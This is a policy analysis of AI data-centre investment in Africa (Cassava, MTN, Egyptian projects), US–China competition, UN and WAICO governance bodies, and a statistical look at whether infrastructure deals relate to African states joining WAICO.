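Cassava hopes to run 40,000 GPUs by 2030, which would need more than 100 MW (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). At that rate of about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 20 MW available in Johannesburg would support around 8,000. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, called the 40,000 figure an aspiration and said there was "no point in just having the GPUs for the sake of it".

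Money is the obvious constraint. Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, mostly for Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). At $45,000 to $60,000 each, the whole sum would buy 17,000 to 22,000 GPUs. The full 40,000 would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, excluding buildings and power.

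Cassava says customers took up the capacity at its Cape Town site sooner than it expected. This is evidence against the fear that Africa has too few customers for AI computing, a fear that badly damaged the Olkaria project. The evidence is limited, because 2,000 GPUs is a small number, South Africa is the easiest market on the continent, and Cassava has an interest in reporting strong demand while it is raising money.

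#### The Egyptian agreement

On 8 September 2026 Cassava signed an agreement in Cairo with Vodafone Business and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric to set up Africa Data Centres Egypt. Vodafone will bring the customers, Cassava will run the centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia, and Elsewedy will build the site and its power supply. The partners plan to include what they call Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre.

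Egypt's communications ministry expects 20 MW over three years and 200 MW eventually, with foreign investment of $200 million at first and $1 billion on completion, according to John Tanner in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. The first sum is plausible because it comes to $10 million per megawatt, the usual cost of an ordinary data centre. The second comes to only $5 million per megawatt, which is too little for any data centre, let alone one full of GPUs. Either Egyptian investors will add a great deal, or the 200 MW target is only an aspiration.

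Vodafone Egypt will co-invest in the data centre, according to TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026), but Williams found no reports of construction milestones or customer contracts by 7 November. Egypt has also had electricity shortages for years.

The agreement fully meets the localisation test. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory* quotes Vodafone Egypt's Mahmoud El-Khatib promising "locally hosted global technologies that ensure data residency within Egypt". But much of the control over Egypt's sovereign AI centre traces back to Britain. Vodacom, a company listed in Johannesburg, holds 55% of Vodafone Egypt, as TechCentral notes, and Britain's Vodafone holds most of Vodacom. Cassava has a Zimbabwean founder but is headquartered in Britain, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Vodafone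 Egypt and Cassava Launch Country's First AI Factory*.

#### MTN

MTN has built less for AI but has experience completing data centres. The first phase of its Lagos centre provides 4.5 MW and cost $100 million, and a second phase of the same size should cost $135 million, according to TechCabal's *MTN Nigeria completes first phase of $235 million data centre* (2025).

In August 2026 MTN formed Africa Data Hub Holding with Tarek Al Ashram, an investor based in the UAE, to build AI infrastructure in South Africa and Nigeria. John Tanner reported in *MTN and UAE investor to build AI infrastructure platforms across Africa* that the first target is 150 MW, 33 times what MTN has running in Lagos. Building that much would cost about $3.9 billion at the Lagos cost per megawatt, and $1.5 billion even at $10 million per megawatt.

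MTN plans to use the centres for its own work and rent out the rest of the capacity, Daily Investor reported. That lowers the risk, because MTN would be its own first customer. Neither Microsoft's project at Olkaria nor Convalt's in Lesotho had a first customer.

### How independent is a cloud that runs on Nvidia chips?

Cassava's Cape Town site and the Stratos Lab cloud (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*) both use Nvidia's chips, and the planned Egyptian centre would too. South Africa therefore has two local alternatives to the American cloud companies, but both use the same American chip supplier.

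Cassava's dependence on American chips would take longer to cause harm than renting from Microsoft, because Washington could block new chips but could not switch off those Cassava already has. Cassava would have about five years to negotiate, wait for another president or find another supplier. Most African governments had much less time before Cassava existed, so the extra time is worth paying something for.

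Of Cassava's five markets, only Egypt is on the American licensing list for advanced chips. American officials can therefore set conditions more easily on the project there than on the others, although it has the most "sovereign" label.

Cassava also uses American technology in other layers of its business. It will sell network security from the Silicon Valley firm Graphiant to South African customers from 2027, according to *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). In October it began hosting Nvidia's Nemotron models, as Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. Hosting Nemotron makes Cassava less dependent on Nvidia than it may appear, because Nvidia publishes the weights and nobody can take back a copy running in Cape Town.

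Cassava's shareholders may matter more. In December 2024 the company announced a $90 million equity investment from a group that included Google and the Development Finance Corporation, an American government lender. If the new $1 billion also comes from American and Gulf investors, Cassava will still have African priorities, but it will struggle to buy Huawei's AI chips even if they become better value.

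### Gulf money and American technology

The United Arab Emirates is the most important supplier after China and the United States. Its investors have reason to look to Africa. Data centres in the Gulf became targets during the war involving the United States, Israel and Iran, and Popa suggests that investors may want to spread that risk. African governments seldom have locations that rich investors badly want, so this gives them an advantage for as long as investors remember the war.

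Emirati money gives African governments and firms more choice of funders and builders, but adds much less to their choice of technology. The UAE needs American licences for its own advanced chips, so its companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. One sign of this is that G42 broke with Huawei before Microsoft invested in it, and its Kenyan project would have run on Microsoft's cloud. The Saudi-backed data centre planned for Egypt's new capital would also provide American computing.

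Investment doesn't always come with these conditions, however. MTN is expanding its work with Huawei in the same year that it took on an Emirati partner, Al Ashram, the chief executive of the data-centre company Gulf Data Hub (w.media's *MTN and UAE investor join forces to build African AI data centers* (2026)). The announcement does not require MTN to remove Chinese equipment from its networks. A private investor in buildings probably cares less about who made a network's radios than a company like G42 does, because G42's whole AI business depends on American chips.

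Nor are Gulf investors especially generous, to judge by the guarantees that G42 reportedly wanted at Olkaria.

### What became of the continental plans

In July 2024, the African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. It encourages governments to write national strategies, train people and share infrastructure. The strategy doesn't bind them, and the Union has little money to reward those who follow it.

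The most ambitious promise is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which leaders announced at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. They expected public, private and philanthropic money but did not say who would give how much. The fund would be nearly five times the combined size of all the African projects that Hung and colleagues examined. None of the announced financing for Cassava's, MTN's or Egypt's projects comes from it. When Cassava needed $1 billion, it went to the Gulf and the United States. Until someone names the contributors, the $60 billion is best read as an estimate of what Africa needs.

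The Africa AI Council has made a little more progress. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital policy, set it up to coordinate AI work across the continent. In March 2026 Smart Africa and the Los Angeles company MeetKai announced a pilot in five countries under the Council's supervision, according to We Are Tech Africa (2026). MeetKai is to install its MKA1 system on local machines for use in African languages in health, farming, education and public administration. Smart Africa promised to name the five countries within weeks.

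The pilot would give a ministry local data and perhaps some operational control. But an American company supplies the central system, so American law would apply to it, and how easily ministries could leave would depend on whether they get the models or only a licence to use them. This is a modest result for a body meant to speak for the continent. Still, five governments buying together on common terms would be the first real case of pooled demand here, and worth copying if it works.

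### Does the rivalry give African states choice or divide them?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that two powers competing for the same customers must offer better terms. Kenya could turn down Microsoft, South African companies can choose among at least four foreign clouds, and anyone with a few good machines can download a Chinese model for free.

But these benefits go mostly to countries that were already attractive. Cassava, for example, chose to put its GPUs in the five countries with the most data centres. Lesotho had only one offer, from a small American company. Advice to play Washington off against Beijing isn't much use to a state without competing offers.

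African governments cause much of the division that weakens them in negotiations with outside powers. Each wants its own national data centre, and they pass localisation laws that keep neighbours' data out and treat a sovereign cloud as a matter of prestige, all without needing any prompting from Washington or Beijing. Pessimists blame outside powers for dividing African states and dealing with them one at a time. Those powers do sign mostly bilateral deals, and the American exports program makes it harder to combine American and Chinese suppliers because it bars Chinese firms from its consortia. Every foreign supplier benefits from the division because it can charge ten small customers more in total than one large one.

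On balance, the rivalry seems to help the larger states somewhat and make little difference to the rest. Smaller states would gain more from sharing a few data centres, under treaties protecting the data each country keeps in another, than from a third or fourth bidder. African states already negotiate as a bloc at the United Nations, where agreeing on a text requires them to give up little. Sharing a data centre is harder because one country gets the building and the jobs, and the others have to trust it with their records.

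## AI governance coalitions inside and outside the United Nations

African states usually speak about AI at the United Nations through the Group of 77 and China, the bloc in which most developing countries agree on joint positions. The bloc has more than 130 members, so a proposal it supports will normally pass in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. But the Assembly can only recommend AI policies to governments.

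China has also founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States set up and leads Pax Silica, which coordinates AI supply chains, and the AI Opportunity Partnership, a looser group of governments that favour light regulation.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can decide | What belonging commits a state to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Recommendations, the UN budget and the creation of new UN bodies | Paying its share of the budget, but not following resolutions on AI |
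| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The content of its annual report | Nothing, since states are not members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups | Nothing binding | Nothing |
| WAICO | States that join its founding agreement | Its Council will set its programme and admit observers | The agreement's terms, once they are in force for that state |
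| Pax Silica | Governments that sign its declaration | Joint projects among those willing | A non-binding promise to cooperate |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | Governments that endorse a joint statement | Nothing binding | A non-binding preference for rules that favour innovation |

### The General Assembly's resolutions

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. The Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March, with more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Chinese one on 1 July, with more than 140. Both deal only with civilian AI and encourage richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to it.

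In the American resolution, the Assembly called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In the Chinese one, it called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which looks like a criticism of American export controls, though the text doesn't name any country. African governments could support both resolutions without losing anything.

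In September 2024 world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on technology, to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. The General Assembly adopted the details by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them. Each year the panel reviews existing research on the risks and benefits of AI, without telling governments which policies to adopt.

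Developing countries had evidently wanted more from the negotiations than they got. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, above all training and other capacity-building, and a real role in the new bodies.

### The vote on the scientific panel

The United States hardened its position after the August consensus. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote.

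The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert had close links to Russian state institutions.

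The other 72 member states cast no vote. Some delegates were probably absent, and a state can also lose its vote by falling two years behind on its UN contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit. Africa's 54 votes are therefore a maximum, and a power seeking them would also need African delegates to attend.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but her main complaint was about the UN's role, so appointing different experts would not have resolved it.

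The objection is weak as a description of the panel, whose 40 experts write a report and cannot regulate anything, but it is stronger as a forecast of what the panel could lead to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also only reviews research, but its first report, in 1990, helped persuade governments to adopt the UN climate convention in 1992. If the AI panel's reports led to a treaty, American companies might have to follow its rules in many of their export markets even if the United States did not join.

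Uruguay's representative, replying for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter" and repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in governing AI. She did not address the American argument about the UN's mandate. The United States disputed whether the UN should deal with AI governance at all, while the Group of 77 assumed it should and argued about who should take part.

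### The Dialogue in Geneva

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a UN News interview that allAfrica republished, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, described a fear among developing countries that AI would leave them behind so quickly that they could never catch up.

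More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the UN dialogue on AI governance. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published by EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two other legal scholars compared the governments' statements. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by the Group of 77 and China and by the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law.

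Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, but it raised human rights only when speaking for itself. Joint statements usually include only what every member can accept, so the absence of human rights from the group's statement doesn't show that each African government is indifferent to them. In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, called for AI to respect human rights.

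The Dialogue cannot pass binding rules, and Ayalew and his colleagues saw little agreement on basic principles of governance. They thought commitments were most likely on access to AI and governments' ability to set conditions on it. Governments will have another chance to make commitments when the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for international cooperation on AI. The proposal gave few administrative details, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement that makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's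 Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes three priorities:

1. Capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy, so that developing countries can use AI
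2. Matching supply with demand, by connecting members that need AI with those that can provide it, and by building open-source software together
3. Support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact

The matching function gives WAICO a commercial role that the UN bodies lack. If a farm ministry needed a tool to recognise crop diseases, WAICO could introduce the ministry to a supplier. China has by far the largest AI industry of any member, so the supplier would often be Chinese.

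Togo, Sudan, Brunei, Iran and Vietnam also signed within weeks, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a third of them African.

Treaties normally enter into force after an agreed number of signatories have ratified them, or given final consent under their own laws. Until then, a signatory has little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement in November, making China the first of the 38 signatories to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The African signatories therefore still had to approve it, and WAICO was not yet fully operating.

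### The arguments over WAICO

Most developing countries had little part in earlier international work on AI. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven leading initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tsinghua University's CISS (2026) also emphasises representation and the 5,000 training places China has offered to developing countries.

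China may look like the steadier partner after Washington's sudden restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). But China may also restrict access, since its agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A ban on new downloads would deprive many African developers of the most useful thing China offers them.

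Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that Chinese companies struggle to charge much for open-weight models, which anyone can run. If the companies cannot earn enough to develop better models, African users may wait longer for upgrades.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to make China's approach to AI seem normal, and officials from member states to then promote it in older and more influential bodies. He argues that this approach puts state control of information ahead of human rights law. In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO.

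Blablová thinks critics may exaggerate WAICO's role in setting norms. She thinks that for now it mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries, but that it could give Beijing a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Even an organisation with few projects could do this by convening the same officials before every important vote.

How much influence a small African member has in WAICO will depend largely on how the Council votes and who funds the organisation. Hárs wrote two days after the signing that the public knew almost nothing about the budget, and Blablová found little more about funding in August. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend largely on each member's capital. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. If WAICO's Council voted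 the same way, African members would have far less influence than their share of the membership suggests. With one vote per state, they would hold about a third of the votes, a slightly larger share than in the General Assembly.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica in December 2025. It aims to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI needs, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The signatories promise to build trusted data centres and models and to protect important technology from "undue access or control by countries of concern", a phrase quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

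By August 2026 the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories. The EU was among them, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). None of the members that Combs listed in June in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) was African, which is surprising for a group concerned with minerals, given the Democratic Republic of Congo's cobalt. Washington has instead dealt with Congo directly, through a minerals agreement that the two governments signed in December 2025.

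Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it well placed. The group has started some practical work, including a scheme to speed shipments through the Panama Canal and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An African mining country might gain more from a similar hub than from a seat at the summit.

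Morocco and Mauritius are among the African states that have joined the looser AI Opportunity Partnership. In June 2026, 35 governments endorsed its joint statement, which favours growth over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Another 19 endorsed it during the General Assembly's opening weeks in September, bringing the total to 54 (Faouzi, *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry*, 2026).

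In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories express only a "desire to pursue" an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. The statement cannot oblige Morocco to buy American chips or remove Chinese equipment. The State Department overstated what the signatories did when it announced that "19 more countries just aligned with the American tech stack".

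Governments don't treat these groups as mutually exclusive. Malaysia, Vietnam, Serbia and Georgia all signed the WAICO agreement before endorsing the American statement. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all American allies, joined the EU in welcoming the UN panel two months after they helped found Pax Silica.

### What African states ask for

African governments have set out their aims in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, at summits, and in the joint statements of the Group of 77. The requests below come up most often. The first three matter most directly to governments buying AI infrastructure. Safety has so far received less attention in the bloc's statements.

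| African request | Chinese position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable computing and the skills to use it | Training, cooperation centres and open-weight models | Sales by American companies, with some federal help |
| Control over African data | Each state should control the data on its territory | Data should move freely, with few duties to store it locally |
| A fair part in writing the rules | A strong UN role, alongside WAICO | No UN governance of AI, and voluntary groups of partners instead |
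| Protection from AI's dangers | Human control, monitoring and emergency systems | National measures, with no global regulator |

#### Computing

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, South Africa won support for a voluntary AI for Africa initiative to widen access to computing, data and skills. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion for developing countries, which Africa would share with Asia and Latin America. At the prices Cassava expected to pay for its GPUs, $3 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

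China's offer of 5,000 training places would come to about 37 for each member of the Group of 77. The training could help a ministry staff a data centre, but the ministry would still need the data centre itself. China's open-weight models are a larger contribution, though Zweifel-Keegan points out that users must still pay for computing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. Running it would take 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million a year to rent in Africa.

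American companies have the stronger hardware, but they sell it at commercial prices. Their offer may be more useful to African governments that can afford it, while the others would gain more from China's training and smaller open-weight models. Neither power has promised African states a fixed amount of computing.

#### Data

The African Union's 2022 data policy framework encourages governments to keep control of their data while letting it move between African countries. China's position is closer to the first aim, since its principle of "cyber sovereignty" gives each government the final say over data and networks on its territory. This suits ministries that want laws requiring data to be stored locally. The US Trade Representative has listed Nigerian and Kenyan local storage rules as trade barriers.

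American policy fits the second aim better, since free movement of data would allow several African countries to share a data centre. But it would also let data leave the continent. Neither approach deals with citizens' rights against their own state. A government that stores all medical records at home can still misuse them, or let a foreign company train its models on them.

#### Representation

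China's position is again closer to that of African governments. Beijing supported the UN panel and the Dialogue, while the United States voted against the panel and called both an overreach. Before the Geneva meeting, Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, asked for an inclusive global framework for AI governance (Whitehead 2026, *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*). In the autumn he appeared in a photograph with representatives of countries endorsing the American-led partnership, so Morocco evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

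Joining a group late gives a government little say over its terms. Morocco and Mauritius endorsed a statement that Washington had published in June, and Togo and Sudan signed an agreement that 29 other countries had already accepted. African states can probably shape WAICO more than the American partnership, because WAICO will have a decision-making Council. Their influence at the UN is more secure, since they keep their votes there as long as they pay their contributions.

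#### Safety

African diplomats' discussions of AI's dangers have included its use in war, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council has called for a common African position on military AI. The UN panel and Dialogue cover only civilian uses, so diplomacy on military AI has to go through other parts of the UN, such as the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

Xi has proposed laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep civilian AI under human control. Chatham House notes that in China, "human control" effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. An African government could adopt the monitoring without that political model, but WAICO has yet to show how it would help. Blablová adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help fix this by encouraging stricter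 testing.

The United States opposes global AI regulation, but its officials intervene when they consider a model dangerous, as they did with Anthropic's newest models in June. A ministry that runs a downloaded model avoids such interventions but must do its own safety testing, because nobody else monitors how the model behaves on its machines. China's training places would be more valuable to such a ministry if some of them taught engineers to do this testing.

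## Whether infrastructure deals change votes and memberships

Kenya borrowed from China to build its data centre at Konza, and in July 2026 it signed the agreement that founded WAICO, the AI organisation that China initiated. The loan may have influenced Kenya's decision to sign, but Kenya may also have had its own reasons to join.

### What influence would look like

A deal has influence if it leads a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what Kenya would have done if it had not borrowed for Konza, so the evidence has to be indirect. The case for influence is stronger if a government changed its position after the deal, similar governments without a deal did not, and the supplier's government had asked for the change. The best evidence would be a government acting against an interest it had previously defended.

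Four other explanations could produce the same votes and memberships:

- **Shared interests.** China supports much of what African governments ask for at the United Nations, so an African state can vote with China while pursuing its own policy.
- **Bloc discipline.** A small delegation without an AI specialist may follow the Group of 77 and China, whoever built its country's data centre.
- **Older alignments.** Some African states have supported Beijing since the 1960s and 1970s, long before Huawei sold them anything.
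- **Selection by the supplier.** A supplier may prefer to finance states that already agree with it. Eswatini, the only African state that recognises Taiwan, is an extreme case, since Beijing does not lend to it.

If the supplier selects its friends, votes lead to infrastructure, which is the reverse of what the influence argument needs.

### What studies of aid, finance and trade found

Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem with aid and trade for decades. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) relies on the rotation of ten of the Council's 15 seats, which countries hold for two-year terms. Joining the Council does not make a country poorer, so a sudden rise in aid when its term begins probably reflects the value of its vote.

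"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used data from 1946 to 2001 and found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it sat on the Council, and aid from UN agencies by 8%. The increase was worth about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to about $45 million and $8 million in years with major diplomatic events. Aid went up around the time of a country's election to the Council and fell back when its term ended.

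The study is strong evidence that Washington pays more when a vote matters more, but it doesn't show that the payments changed any votes. Researchers could use the same method to study AI infrastructure deals, but they would need many more deals than there are now. The Democratic Republic of Congo signed its minerals agreement with Washington in December 2025, weeks before it took a Security Council seat, but its cobalt explains the timing at least as well as its vote does.

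In *Does US Aid Buy UN Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concluded that American aid led recipients to vote with the United States in the General Assembly. The effect came mainly from grants and general budget support, which is money that a government can spend as it likes. A data centre is closer to project aid, because the government cannot use it to cover other expenses, such as teachers' salaries.

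The evidence on Chinese aid points more towards selection. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examined Chinese state finance to Africa from 2000 to 2013, separating aid in the strict sense from less generous, more commercial finance. Foreign policy, including how countries voted at the UN, mainly explained who got the aid, while economic interests better explained the commercial finance. According to AidData, which supplied the records, an African country that voted with China 10% more of the time would get 86% more aid.

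Suppose two countries each receive $100 million from China, and one of them then starts to vote with China more often for its own reasons. If China raises that country's aid to $186 million, a later comparison will show that the country with more Chinese money votes with China more often, even though the money did not change its votes. The loan for Konza resembles the kind of finance that followed votes, since its grant element of 55.6% is well above the 25% that rich countries then required before they counted a loan as aid.

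Two other studies conclude that economic ties do change votes. In *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) studied African and Latin American countries from 1992 to 2006. China's trade with Africa grew from about $10 billion in 2000 to $55 billion in 2006. They found that the more a country traded with China, the more closely its UN votes on human rights in particular countries matched China's. Their method tries to account for the possibility that friendly relations increase trade, so they interpret the result as trade changing policy.

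Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022) found in *Hidden Strings Attached?* that countries that received Chinese finance moved closer to China in General Assembly votes, and that commercially oriented finance mattered most. This need not contradict Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues. China may give its cheapest finance to governments that already support it, while commercial projects give other governments new reasons to stay on good terms with it. Both processes would produce a correlation between finance and votes, so researchers who test for only one can easily mistake the other for it.

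Votes are also a rough measure of what governments want. Researchers often use the share of resolutions on which two states vote alike. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) pointed out in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* that this share can change when the Assembly's agenda does. If Zambia votes with China on 80 of 100 resolutions one year, and the next year's agenda repeats those 100 and adds 20 that everyone supports, their agreement rises from 80% to 83% (100 of 120), though neither government has changed its mind.

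All five studies of money and votes use total aid, finance or trade, and none separates out digital projects. The closest work is the Carters' study of Huawei, which measures domestic repression rather than UN votes. It would also be difficult to find the effect of one data centre in data on total finance. The full Konza loan is only about 3% of Kenya's debt to China Eximbank, so if Kenya did move towards China, researchers could not easily separate the data centre's effect from the railway's.

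### Which African states signed the WAICO agreement

Ten African states were among the 29 that signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They were Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed on 31 July. SESEC's August list of 37 members includes all 13 African states.

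Reports in November counted 38 founding members without naming the extra one, so the African total is 13 or possibly 14.

Togo sent its digital minister, Cina Lawson, while Sudan and Tanzania signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, Fudan University reported. Ethiopia's innovation minister signed in person. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the ministry said that joining reflected the country's commitment to AI and to international cooperation on technology. The statement mentions no loan or project, but a government that had signed in return for one would be unlikely to announce it.

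Eleven African countries endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, according to *India AI Impact Summit*, an article from CIPESA, a Ugandan research group on digital policy. India is not a major supplier of data centres in Africa, yet it won nearly as many African endorsements as China won signatures. However, a declaration commits a government to less than a treaty does. CIPESA calls the African response lukewarm, and only two African heads of state attended. Most African governments join few AI initiatives of any kind, so a state's absence from WAICO doesn't mean that it refused to join.

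### Membership and infrastructure compared

The table below shows what each country had before the last African signature on 31 July 2026. A Chinese-backed data centre is a national data centre that a Chinese company has built or is building, or any data centre that a Chinese company operates. The entries come from the lists by Bagwandeen and Richardson and colleagues. An American-backed project is an AI infrastructure deal in which an American company supplies or has agreed to supply buildings, cloud services, networks or models. Stalled and unbuilt projects count, because a promise can also give leverage. "No record" means only that these sources list none.

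| Country | Signed WAICO | Chinese-backed data centre | American-backed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Yes | No record | No record |
| Cameroon | Yes | Huawei-built | No record |
| Congo (Brazzaville) | Yes | No record | No record |
| Ethiopia | Yes | No record | No record |
| Kenya | Yes | Konza | Olkaria, stalled; Oracle cloud region |
| Lesotho | Yes | No record | Kobong, at feasibility stage |
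| Mozambique | Yes | Huawei-built | No record |
| Senegal | Yes | Diamniadio | No record |
| South Africa | Yes | Huawei-built | Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud regions |
| Sudan | Yes | No record | No record |
| Tanzania | Yes | Huawei-built | No record |
| Togo | Yes | No record | No record |
| Zambia | Yes | Chinese-operated | No record |
| Angola | No | No record | Cybastion's work with Angola Telecom |
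| Egypt | No | Huawei-built | No record before November 2026 |
| Ghana | No | Huawei-built | No record |
| Namibia | No | Chinese-operated | American-operated data centre |
| Nigeria | No | Huawei-built | Amazon site in Lagos |
| Rwanda | No | No record | OpenAI and Anthropic agreements |
| Zimbabwe | No | Huawei-built | No record |
| The other 34 states | No | No record | No record |

Seven of the 12 African countries with a Chinese-backed data centre signed up to WAICO (58%), compared with six of the other 42 (14%). If the 13 signatories had been drawn at random from Africa's 54 states, seven or more would have come from those 12 countries about four times in 1,000. The link between Chinese data centres and WAICO membership is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided the lists are reasonably complete.

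The list of countries with Chinese-backed centres may be incomplete, since Bagwandeen counts at least ten and many Chinese contracts are confidential. If ten more non-members had such centres, the membership rate among countries with one would fall to seven in 22, or 32%, compared with six in 32, or 19%, among the rest. Unrecorded centres in Algeria or Ethiopia would widen the gap instead.

American projects offer a way to test the influence argument. Three of the seven countries with one (43%) signed the Chinese-led agreement, compared with 10 of the other 47 (21%). It is implausible that an agreement with Convalt made Lesotho more likely to join an organisation in Shanghai. A gap this large would arise about a fifth of the time at random, so it may be due to chance, or something else, such as an active digital ministry, may both attract foreign suppliers of every kind and lead a country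 to join international bodies.

Economic size is one possible explanation for the link between having a Chinese-backed data centre and signing. Four of Africa's ten largest economies (South Africa, Algeria, Kenya and Ethiopia) signed, twice the rate for the continent's other countries. Five of the ten have a Chinese-backed data centre, more than three times the rate for the others. Larger states can afford data centres and can send ministers to Shanghai, so size alone would produce some link.

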